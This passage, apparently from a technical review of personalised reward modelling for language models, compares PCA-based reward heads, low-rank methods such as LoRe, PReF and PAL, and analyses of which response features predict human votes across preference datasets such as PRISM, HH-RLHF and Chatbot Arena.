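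The researchers also tested their method on gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-following language model without this kind of reward training. They report that the method beat the single head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those percentages match its gains over the random heads. The method scored 0.830 on RewardBench and 0.796 on RPR, compared with 0.759 and 0.746 for the single head and 0.770 and 0.630 for the random heads. Its gains over the single head were therefore 9.4% and 6.7%. The random heads did much worse than the single head on RPR, so the choice of directions clearly mattered there.

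More examples generally helped, although accuracy on RewardBench levelled off after about 15. Accuracy also stopped improving beyond 100 heads. With only three examples, results were unstable and fewer heads sometimes worked better, probably because three comparisons are too few to weight 100 heads reliably.

These tests all adapt the reward to an attribute, such as humour, rather than to a person. Within one type of criterion, the correct response is nearly always the one with more of the named quality, but a person may want humour in one conversation and rigour in another. Pitis and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to relabel the RPR data as five invented users might, then to infer each user's profile from a few ratings. Their reward model matched 69.6% of the labels with profiles inferred from eight ratings and 76.2% with 32, compared with 80.3% with the true profiles. The different method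 means these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that a whole user is harder to infer than one attribute. Pitis and colleagues also caution that synthetic preferences may not match real users' preferences.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) later tested adaptation on real people, using 1,287 PRISM users and 40 people who rated summaries of Reddit posts. It held out half of the users in each dataset to serve as new users.

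### What the individual heads capture

Luo and colleagues also scored the 100 leading heads one at a time. With Gemma-2B, head 9 was the best on humour, with an accuracy of 0.964 against 0.690 for the single head, and tied for best on user-friendliness, with 0.798 against 0.506. Head 12 was the best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The researchers take this as evidence that the heads capture diverse preferences and are interpretable.

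Each attribute's score comes from the same test data used to choose its best head, which makes the scores too high. If 100 heads guessed independently on 80 comparisons, we would expect the best to get about 64% right. Luck can't explain head 9's score of 0.964 on humour, so the head evidently tracks something that the humorous responses share. But a developer who had to choose a head before seeing the test data might not have chosen that one. On scientific rigour, even the best head only matched the single head, at 0.881.

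A high score doesn't establish what a head measures. Head 9 could be responding to informality, which might help with both humour and user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not examine most of the heads by hand, and they leave open whether the later ones capture subtle preferences or noise. PCA makes every direction perpendicular to the others, although people's tastes may overlap. Sparse autoencoders, which represent each embedding with a few active features, don't have this restriction and can be applied to the same difference vectors.

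Comparing attributes' weights across all 100 heads is another way to interpret the model. For Gemma-2B, the weights for storytelling had correlations of about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, while scientific rigour had a correlation of −0.35 with storytelling. Luo and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be redundant and that others conflict. These relationships could be useful for designing benchmarks because they don't require naming any head, but they depend on the examples that set the weights, and GPT-4 Turbo may write humorous responses and stories in similar ways.

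### Why the first component predicts choices

The four-pair example shows that the first component can be useless for prediction, but in Luo and colleagues' tests it was the best single head overall. With Gemma-2B, it scored 0.735 on both RewardBench and RPR, while the trained single head scored 0.733 and 0.714. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the first component having the largest variance, which they equate with being the most informative. Sun and van der Schaar add that it matches the majority preference. Variance alone can't explain the result, because the first component also has the largest variance in the four-pair example, where it is useless for prediction.

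The model supplying the embeddings may have already learned what people prefer. Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B were both reward models from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024). That paper shows how much reward training changes an embedding. When they froze the original Gemma-2B and trained only a small network on top, the network predicted 63.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.1% when they let training adjust the model itself.

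To predict choices, a reward model has to separate preferred responses from rejected ones along the direction that its final layer uses to compute the score. Some pairs end up far apart in that direction, while others stay close together or fall in the wrong order. The difference vectors would then vary greatly along it, even after centring, and PCA could find it without using the votes. The first component would be roughly the reward model's existing score. It would approximate the population direction, the single direction that best describes what raters prefer in common, because the model had already learned that direction in an earlier round of training.

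The training data make this more plausible. Luo and colleagues don't specify which version of the Gemma-2B reward model they used, but the group has published at least two on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Their pages, Hugging Face's *Gemma 2B rewardmodel baseline* and *GRM Gemma 2B sftreg*, list the same mixture of ratings that Luo and colleagues later used for PCA. If they used either version, those ratings had shaped the embedding before PCA began. The Llama model probably learned from a different collection, since Yang and colleagues trained their 8B model on about 700,000 preferences.

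A direct test would measure the angle between the first component and the weights in the reward model's original final layer. A small angle would mean that PCA had mostly recovered the old reward. Gemma-2-9b-it provides a less direct test because it had not gone through this reward training. The weighted components still worked on that model, but their accuracy on RPR was 0.796, below the 0.900 and 0.931 from the two smaller reward models. Luo and colleagues report scores for individual heads only for the reward models, so it is unclear whether the first component predicts choices without that earlier training.

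## The case for shared reward functions with a weight for each person

PCA ignores who cast each vote, so the components that Luo and colleagues extract can't show which preferences go together in one person. Personalisation methods use the raters' identities, so someone who has rated only a few responses can benefit from everyone else's ratings. Recommender systems for films and shopping have worked this way for years.

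### A table of people by items

Picture a table with a row for each person, a column for each film and a score in every cell. Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody has seen more than a small fraction of the films. A recommender system can fill the gaps by assuming that the full table P is the product of two much smaller ones:

P = W × R

Each row of W holds one person's user weights, and each column of R holds one film's scores on K basis rewards. The basis rewards might correspond to something like suspense or romance, but they come without names. To predict a person's score for a film, the system multiplies each of the film's K scores by the person's weight for that basis reward and adds up the results. With 1,000 people, 10,000 films and K = 5, the full table of scores has 10 million cells, while W and R together have 55,000. When Ana rates a film, her rating helps determine that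 film's column in R, which the system also uses to predict how much Ben will like the film.

Collaborative ranking applies the same idea to comparisons. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, treated a purchase of one product over another as a comparison, and linked the problem to matrix completion, the statistical problem of filling in a partly observed table. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, credit earlier groups led by Rendle and Liu with first combining a low-rank table with a Bradley–Terry model. They also worked out roughly how many comparisons each person has to make:

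K × (1 + items / people) × log²(items + people)

If there are as many people as items, this number depends mainly on the rank and grows only slowly with the size of the table. For a person modelled alone, it would grow at least in proportion to the number of items. The saving depends on everyone judging items by the same few features.

Such a table works poorly for chatbot responses. Many people watch the same film, but nearly every response is new, and perhaps only one person will ever read it, so its column in R would be based on a single comparison. The table also has no column for a response that nobody has rated yet, and developers need to score such responses during training. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the columns of R with a function that calculates the basis scores from the response's embedding.

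### How LoRe works

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, starts with embeddings of 4,096 numbers from a ready-made reward model, which Bose and colleagues leave unchanged. In their experiments, they add a matrix A with K rows and 4,096 columns, which turns the embedding into K basis rewards:

(r_1, …, r_K) = A e(x, y)

Each person's weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1, then combine these rewards into a score. LoRe fits A and everyone's weights together, using ratings from a group called seen users. The penalty for one rating is the usual Bradley–Terry one, −log σ(w_u · A z), where z is again the pair's difference vector. LoRe averages this penalty over each person's ratings, then finds the matrix and weights that minimize the sum of these averages. Averaging within each person stops the people with the most ratings from dominating the basis. For a new person, LoRe keeps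 the matrix fixed and fits only that person's weights.

Two basis rewards would be enough for Ana and Ben, who both like concise responses but disagree about warmth:

r_1 = conciseness + 2 × warmth

r_2 = conciseness − 2 × warmth

Ana's weights are (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1). Someone who doesn't care about warmth would have weights of (½, ½), which cancel the warmth and keep the conciseness.

Suppose a new user, Dan, rates three pairs that differ only in warmth and picks the warmer response in two of them. The weights that best fit his choices are about 0.67 and 0.33, which imply a mild preference for warmth. They also imply that he likes conciseness as much as Ana and Ben do, although none of his ratings involved length. This is a reasonable guess if Dan resembles the people whose ratings shaped the basis. But if he prefers long answers, no weights can represent that preference, however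 many ratings he gives.

### Why a new person needs few ratings

With K = 8, the matrix A contains 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, which everyone shares. Each new person adds eight weights, and any seven determine the eighth because all eight add up to 1. A separate linear reward for that person would have 4,096 weights. For 1,000 people, LoRe would need 40,768 numbers in total, compared with about 4.1 million for separate rewards.

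Suppose the new person has rated nine pairs. Nine ratings can't determine 4,096 weights, because infinitely many combinations would fit all nine choices but predict different answers for a tenth pair. With only seven free numbers, there is far less of this ambiguity. Nine binary ratings can still produce only 512 different patterns of answers, so they place a person only roughly within the basis. Most of the information needed comes from the seen users, whose ratings determine A.

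The number of seen users matters as well as the number of ratings. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed how far a reward model's error on its training ratings can differ from its error on the whole population. They proved an upper limit for this difference. For a large number m of raters who each give n ratings, it is roughly proportional to

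√((within / n + between) / m)

Here "within" is how much the model's error varies across one person's ratings, and "between" is how much the average error varies from person to person. More ratings from the same people reduce only the first term, so the limit stays above zero even if 20 raters give a million ratings each. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest when every rating comes from a different person, although one rating each would reveal very little about anyone's weights. If everyone in the population agrees, a personalised model can't beat the best shared reward and will generally need more data to do as well.

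### Choosing the questions to ask

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method called PReF. It also gives each person a weighted sum of shared rewards, but it allows negative weights and trains a whole small language model to calculate the rewards instead of adding a matrix to fixed embeddings.

Joint fitting is difficult because the best weights depend on the rewards and vice versa. Training can settle on a poor combination, depending on the random starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid a random start by building a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, with a 1 where the person chose the first response and a 0 where they chose the second. They then apply singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA that finds the closest low-rank approximation to a table. This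 gives rough weights and rewards, which they refine by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. They also penalise large weights, since doubling every weight and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

PReF also chooses which pairs a new person should rate. After each answer, it calculates how uncertain the person's weights are in every direction, then looks for a pair whose responses differ most along the most uncertain direction. If someone's first answers all concerned length, for example, the next pair might contrast a formal response with a casual one. PReF can also have a language model write such a pair. In the researchers' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. A separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as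 much data as PReF to perform equally well.

The main drawback is that PReF needs several people to rate the same pairs, and most datasets don't include such overlap. PRISM has none, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate users until each prompt had 50 ratings. They also built a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for long or short responses. They tested the method on 28 volunteers, but with base rewards learned from the simulated users.

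### Ideal points instead of directions

With a reward that is linear in length, a longer response always scores higher or always scores lower. A person who wants about 300 words, and dislikes both 100 and 600, doesn't fit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in the embedding space, and they prefer whichever response is closer to it:

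score = −(distance from the response to the person's ideal point)²

PAL shares information between people by treating each person's ideal point as a mixture of K prototypes, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. A neural network learns how to measure distance. Everyone shares the network and the prototypes, so a new person again needs only K weights.

Suppose one prototype's ideal length is 100 words and the other's is 500. A person who weights them equally has an ideal of 300. With length measured in hundreds of words, the squared distance from this person's ideal is 0 for a 300-word response and 1 for a 400-word response, a difference of 1. The squared distances from the two prototypes' ideals average 4 for the 300-word response and 5 for the 400-word response, which is also a difference of 1.

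When PAL computes distance with a linear map, mixing the prototypes' positions always gives the same comparisons as mixing their scores. This follows from algebra in the PAL paper, though Chen and colleagues don't draw the conclusion. This version of PAL is therefore a set of shared reward functions with a weight for each person, where each function measures closeness to one prototype. If a more complex neural network replaces the linear map, the equivalence is no longer exact.

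A second version lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so the same person can want short code but long stories. Bose and colleagues point out that it is a special case of their formula.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of ratings each person must give grows with K rather than with the length of the embedding. But the guarantee takes this form only if the number of users is at least on the order of the square of the embedding's length, which is about 17 million people for an embedding with 4,096 entries. Guarantees like this are usually pessimistic, so PAL may work well with far fewer users, but the proof doesn't show that it does. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that PAL can't represent new users who fall outside the range of its prototypes.

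*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) calculates the weights from known traits such as age and education, so it can serve someone who has never rated anything. The paper gives the example of a child and a scientist who both ask what a star is. However, this approach assigns the same preferences to any two people with the same recorded traits.

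### Results on simulated users and real raters

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users from PersonalLLM, a dataset of 10,402 prompts with responses from eight language models. Ten existing reward models had scored every response. The researchers created each user by drawing ten random weights and using them to combine the ten scores. They made 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 new users with nine each.

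The experiments also used real votes from 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half of these raters were seen users, and the other half were new users who supplied 50 ratings each. The table gives the held-out accuracy for seen and new users combined. The shared reward is a single linear reward fitted to everyone's ratings.

| Test | Ready-made reward model | One shared reward | PAL | LoRe |
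|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 77.3% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| Simulated users, moderately diverse | 77.9% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| Simulated users, near uniform | 83.2% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| Reddit, 100 ratings per seen rater | 56.8% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| Reddit, 150 ratings per seen rater | 56.8% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 66.5% |

LoRe came first in every row, and its lead over the shared reward was largest among the very diverse simulated users, at 7.4 points. But the researchers built these users' preferences to have a low rank, so the result can't show whether real preferences do. Each user's reward function is a mixture of ten others, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, which is the structure LoRe assumes. LoRe still had to approximate those ten functions from a different model's embeddings, so the result shows that the method can find a shared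 basis when one exists.

The simulated choices were also unusually easy to predict. Each comparison pitted a user's highest-scoring response against their lowest-scoring one, and the users never made mistakes. Even the "near uniform" users mostly followed one or two of the ten reward models. Their squared weights add up to 0.55 on average, where ten equal weights would give 0.1 and a single reward model would give 1. (This average comes from the formula for the random weights, not from the paper.)

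The Reddit result is better evidence about people, but the gain is much smaller. With 150 ratings per seen rater, LoRe beat the shared reward by 2.8 points, while each method's accuracy typically varied by about one point between random splits of the data. With 100 ratings, the lead was 5.6 points. The extra ratings raised the shared reward by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9, so some of LoRe's initial advantage may have come from the shared reward having too little data. Each rater had around 2,000 comparisons available for training, and using all of them would show whether LoRe keeps its lead. The basis also came from only 20 people, which is a problem given the analysis by Barreto and colleagues.

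PAL was also less accurate on real votes than on artificial ones. Chen and colleagues reported 91.6% accuracy for new users on the same Reddit summaries, with just ten ratings from each. But they had replaced the real votes with a rule under which a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one. When Bose and colleagues tested PAL on real votes, it scored about 64%. Their tests used a smaller network, which explains part of the drop, but a small version of PAL still reached 74.7% on the rule-based votes.

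Real raters may differ more than these datasets suggest. Chen and colleagues argue that strict instructions make ratings uniform because raters apply the instructions instead of their own tastes. They include the Reddit summaries among the datasets collected this way. On real comparisons of AI-generated images, they found that PAL could beat the best earlier model with a single prototype, and therefore no personalisation. LoRe's reported gain was larger on PRISM, where participants followed their own tastes more freely, but a reported fault in the code makes that result hard to rely on.

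The experiments also leave the size of the basis uncertain. Bose and colleagues used held-out ratings to choose a rank between 2 and 50 for each dataset, but their results tables don't list the ranks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy on PRISM improved little beyond six base rewards. That number depends partly on the language models that supplied the extra ratings and partly on the test's limit of 40 ratings per new user, since estimating more weights would take more ratings.

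### Reusing a basis as people change

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) builds on the shared basis but changes how a new person gets their weights. A neural network takes the person's ratings and produces a range of plausible weights in one step, with no fitting. This could help when a person has given only a few ratings and many different weights would be consistent with those ratings.

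Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, relies more heavily on the basis. She wants to stop an AI system from locking in the values of the people who first trained it. A developer would learn a basis once, with a method such as LoRe, and keep a personalised reward model for each rater. Some of these models form a jury. For each prompt, a language model proposes several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer asks new people a small set of questions, fits their weights on the original basis and adds them to the pool of jurors.

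Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She gave each group its own typical weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Twenty-first-century progressives, for example, had an average weight of −0.4 on authority, compared with 1.2 for 16th-century traditionalists. She dropped LoRe's ban on negative weights to allow for such reversals. Reward models fitted to the simulated people's comparisons ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs correctly.

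Freedman specified the basis in these experiments rather than learning it. She took the six concerns from a modern questionnaire and set how strongly each response expressed them, so the basis was correct for every century by design. She notes that researchers have validated the six concerns across present-day populations but not across time.

She also proves a bound on how far the jury can differ from the population. The bound accounts for errors in fitting the jurors' weights, the limited size of the jury, and the age of the older jurors' ratings. But the proof represents each person by the weights on the fixed basis that come closest to their real preferences, so it leaves out anything the basis can't express. If today's raters never see two responses that differ in how they treat some future moral question, a basis learned from their ratings is unlikely to include that question, and later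 jurors who care about it will have no weight to put on it.

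## The case that preferences belong to the dataset that measured them

A basis learned from ratings can include only qualities on which the rated responses differed. Movva and colleagues therefore ask separately how the paired responses in a dataset differ and which of those differences predict people's choices. They applied their method, What's In My Human Feedback, to seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and a collection of Reddit comments. In each dataset, a few features predicted much of what people chose. But most of the features were specific to that dataset, and some of the shared ones had opposite effects in different datasets.

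### From difference vectors to named features

Like Luo and colleagues, Movva and colleagues start with the difference vector of each pair. Their embeddings have 1,536 entries and come from a general-purpose OpenAI model, not a reward model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each difference vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list. If d_j is the direction of feature j and z_j is its strength in a given pair, the network tries to make

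z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + … + z_32d_32

as close as possible to the original vector, while allowing an average of only four strengths per pair to differ from zero. A strength is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if response B has more. In the hot dog example, a feature for definite answers would be positive if A is the response that says yes, and a feature for medical advice would be zero. With PCA, nearly every component contributes a little to every pair, so it is hard to say what any one of them represents. A feature that is active in a tenth of the pairs is easier to describe.

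The researchers chose the numbers 32 and four themselves. Longer lists contained more near-duplicates and predicted votes no better, but they made finer distinctions. On Community Alignment, a list of 128 gave 72 distinct features, compared with 24 from the list of 32.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only the features whose descriptions also fit other pairs. Nothing up to this point involves the votes. They come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

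P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The coefficient β_j measures how much feature j matters when length is held constant. Both z_j and ℓ are in standard deviations, so if β_j is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises a 50% chance to 60%. Without the length term, any feature that tends to come with longer responses would look like a preference in a dataset where people choose long responses.

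Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in response A's predicted win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, an effect of +20 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time, not 70%.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if the paired responses differ on it, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response people chose. If both responses in every pair have the same religious outlook, as in the earlier example of secular condolences, the strength z is zero for every pair. Then βz is zero whether β is 5 or −5, so both values fit the votes equally well.

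A preference can also be measurable without being expressed. In 11% of HH-RLHF pairs, the responses differ in whether they offer affirmation or good wishes, but this difference has no effect on the predicted win rate. Perhaps nobody cares about it, or perhaps opposite tastes cancel out, as with Ana and Ben's views on warmth.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much measured preferences depend on where the responses come from. Both used the same wording to ask people to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models. The features Movva and colleagues found in it mostly concern tone and refusal, such as whether a response gives any real information about abortion or declines to state an opinion. Community Alignment prompted one model to write several responses representing "diverse values". Those responses are fairly consistent in style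 but differ in content; for example, one recommends luxury and another thrift, or one respects tradition and another doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues use a survey of 15,000 people in five countries to explain why one model produced a wider range of values than 21 models did. Participants chose between responses that varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales. When the 21 models answered the same questions in English, nearly all gave secular and self-expressive answers, a range that matched only 41% of people.

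Sampling a model repeatedly does little to widen that range. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one concerned with security. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

They then tested whether the difference matters for training. They kept PRISM's prompts but used three sets of candidate responses: the original ones from 21 models, ordinary samples from one Llama model, and diverse samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and always chose the response closer to a target value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on the original responses or the ordinary samples hardly moved towards the target, and GPT-4o preferred them to the untrained model only about half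 the time. With the diverse samples, it preferred the fine-tuned model between 70% and 90% of the time. GPT-4o applied the same preference to all three sets, so the difference in results must come from the responses.

In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, three of the four responses came from a request for diverse values, and the fourth was Llama's default answer. Raters may often have been choosing an ordinary answer over three that each pushed a particular outlook. This could explain part of their strong preference for concrete, practical suggestions (+36 points) and against cultural or spiritual reflections (−25 points). Comparing the diverse responses only with each other would show how much of these effects remains.

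### How much a few features predict

To find out how much of people's choices the features account for, Movva and colleagues used all 32 together to predict the votes. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. For example, if a model gives A chances of 0.8 and 0.4 in two pairs that A won, and 0.5 and 0.3 in two pairs that B won, A's chance is higher in the winning pair in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

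Because the votes are noisy, the researchers fine-tuned a reward model on each dataset to estimate a realistic upper limit on performance. They also fitted a regression to the full embeddings to show how much information the sparse autoencoder discards. The last column of the table gives the features' gain over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share of gain |
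|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features achieve about two thirds of the possible gain, even though only four are active in a typical pair. (The mean of the five shares is 67%, and dividing the average gains gives 65%.) An earlier account of the method, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covered six datasets and found that five to ten concepts in each explained much of what the embeddings could predict.

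The results vary widely around the average. In Chatbot Arena the features do almost as well as the reward model, but in HH-RLHF they miss most of the signal it captures. The sparse autoencoder accounts for less than a third of the HH-RLHF shortfall, since even the full embedding reaches only 0.647. One reason the embedding falls short is that it covers the responses without the prompt. Adding terms for how the prompt and response interact raised the figure to 0.674, which still leaves a large gap. HH-RLHF's raters may have cared partly about how well a response suited the request, which can't be judged from the response alone.

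The 89% that Vodrahalli and colleagues report for their 21 categories most likely measures coverage, not how well the categories predict votes. Movva and colleagues' features come from the responses alone, so their share of the gain could have been close to zero. Their 67%, though lower, is therefore much better evidence that a few dimensions matter to raters.

It is also a narrower claim, which leaves out questions with objectively correct answers and compares against a reward model that is far from perfect. More importantly, each dataset has its own list of preferences. Across all seven datasets, the researchers named 160 features, 98 of which predict votes. Many of these overlap, but the result supports several short lists, which may or may not combine into one.

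### Where the datasets agree and where they conflict

Most of the features that predict votes are specific to one dataset. PRISM's include neutral discussion of religion (+9 points) and a lack of substantive information about Israel and Palestine (−18 points). Reddit's include personal anecdotes, and HH-RLHF's include several kinds of clarifying question. These differences are only weak evidence against a universal basis. PRISM participants were encouraged to raise contentious subjects, so features about those subjects were likely to appear only there. Movva and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so nothing in the training encouraged shared features, even where one feature could have served two datasets.

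For a better comparison, the researchers chose 12 features general enough to occur in several datasets. A smaller version of GPT-5 read 10,000 random pairs from each dataset and marked which response had more of each feature. The effects of several features changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone is a clear advantage in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage in PRISM, where it has the largest effect of the 12 features. Reddit users favor a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators penalize it. The researchers picked features that seemed interesting, so the comparison shows that signs can change but not how often they do.

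When the datasets disagree, Reddit and Chatbot Arena tend to be on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. The first two record votes by people using a public website for their own purposes, while the other three record ratings by people who were paid to give them. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) suggest why this might matter. Someone who knows their answer is on record may choose a recommendation for a nature documentary over one for the reality show they would rather watch, so the two groups could have the same tastes and still give opposite ratings. Reddit's data also differ because people wrote the comments, and the "choice" compares vote totals instead of recording one person's decision between two responses.

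Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting are features that recur across the datasets. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists counts 48 points against a response, although annotators disagree about this feature more than any other. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text count 19 points in a response's favor. The recurrence of directness tells us less than it seems to, because its closest equivalent in PRISM is giving an informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, which is close to the minimum anyone expects from a response.

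In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence of a preference for formatting. They asked a language model which response in each pair had more of a given trait, then scored how far its answers agreed with people's choices beyond chance, on a scale from −1 to 1 that gives less weight to traits that rarely apply. Structured formatting scored 0.17 in Chatbot Arena, the highest of any trait. In MultiPref, a dataset annotated by both experts and non-experts, formatting scored between 0.22 and 0.26 in all four groups of human annotators, so this preference, at least, doesn't depend much on expertise.

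In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used one language model to grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with what the user had claimed. The table shows how often the preferred response in each pair agreed more with the user. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
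|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise each dataset by subtracting the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable response from the percentage in which they chose the more agreeable one. This gives 10.6 points for HH-RLHF and 8.6 for Chatbot Arena. But when the responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one equally often in both datasets. The apparent difference in preference comes entirely from HH-RLHF having fewer ties, so it reflects what the datasets could measure. In Community Alignment, by contrast, annotators showed almost no preference for agreement even when the responses differed.

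The type of claim also matters. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the role each project gives its raters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may be thinking more about values.

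### Common dimensions with different weights

Someone who believes in a universal basis can accept all these results. The dimensions may be the same everywhere while their weights depend on the context, as in Bose and colleagues' formula if a dataset or community replaces the person. If informality is one of the dimensions, Reddit has a positive weight on it and PRISM a negative one. The conflict even seems to require a common dimension, because we can say the two datasets disagree only if we measure informality the same way in both. Vodrahalli and colleagues already accept that the importance of their categories varies by topic.

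Li and colleagues put this idea into practice with 19 attributes fixed in advance. Nine describe style, such as formality and sarcasm, and ten, such as security and tradition, come from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. To teach small models to recognise each attribute, they had a large Llama model rewrite Reddit comments with more or less of it while keeping the rest the same. Another model then learned how much weight to give each attribute when predicting which comments did well in a community. Among the 45 communities studied, scholarly ones gave more weight to verbosity and support groups to empathy. The system's accuracy was on average 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's.

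This shows that one list can be used in many communities, but not that the list is sufficient. The model also takes the full comment as input, so the attributes may not account for all of its success. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, they show how much an attribute matters to a community, but not whether the community likes or dislikes it. All 45 communities are also on Reddit and share one voting system, so the test doesn't cover the differences between Reddit and paid annotators.

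A feature's sign can also change between datasets when neither the dimensions nor the weights differ. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2 and jokes a weight of −0.5, and the responses in each pair differ by one unit on both. The funnier response then wins 82% of the time if it is also the more accurate one, and 8% of the time if it is the less accurate one. In a dataset where the best chatbot often jokes, the funnier response might be the more accurate one in 80% of pairs, and it would win 67% of the time. If it were the more accurate one in only 20% of pairs, it would win 22% of the time. A regression that controlled only for length would give jokes a positive coefficient in the first dataset and a negative one in the second. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be what causes people's choices.

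Having Chatbot Arena's users and PRISM's participants rate the same pairs of responses would help settle this. If they still disagreed about jokes, the difference between the datasets would have to come from the people or from what each project asked of them. If they agreed, it would come from the responses.

To test whether the dimensions are common, researchers could learn a list of 32 features from six of the datasets, keep the features fixed, and fit only the weights on part of the seventh. If this list predicted the rest of the seventh dataset's votes as well as a list learned from that dataset, the result would strongly support the universal view. If it did much worse, the seventh dataset would contain preferences that features from the other six can't represent. The list has to stay at 32 features, because a long enough list can represent anything in the embedding. Even if the list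 predicted the votes well, it would have limited practical value unless researchers could also predict the weights, because a developer entering a new setting still wouldn't know whether people there prefer responses with jokes.

The nearest existing evidence comes from *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes models that predict which of two texts people find funnier. One trained on Reddit data was right 83% of the time on Reddit but only 52% and 51% of the time on two other datasets, barely better than guessing. Models trained on those two datasets scored 72% and 61% on Reddit. These scores would also be close to 50% if tastes in humour had nothing in common across datasets, so something carries over. But each model kept its original weights on the new datasets, so the failures are what one would expect on either view.

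A failure to transfer may also come from gaps in the training data rather than differences in taste. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including HH-RLHF, and tested them all on the same responses. Their performance depended partly on whether the training pairs covered the kinds of comparison in the test. A list learned from six datasets could therefore fail on the seventh because the responses within the earlier pairs never differed in the relevant way. A fair test would first have to check that the same differences were measurable in all seven.

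## Whether the ratings single out one basis

Two teams could fit a low-rank model to the same ratings, predict every vote equally well and still report different preferences. The model multiplies a table of basis directions by each person's weights, and many different tables and weights have the same product, so more data wouldn't show which team's preferences are right.

### Different bases with the same predictions

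Let V be the table whose K columns are the basis directions, and let w be a person's user weights. The person's reward is

r(x, y) = e(x, y) · Vw

Replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w, where R is any invertible K × K matrix, leaves every score and predicted choice unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. Eldagla and colleagues add that the penalties in their training objective can't single out one basis either, because they depend only on the same products.

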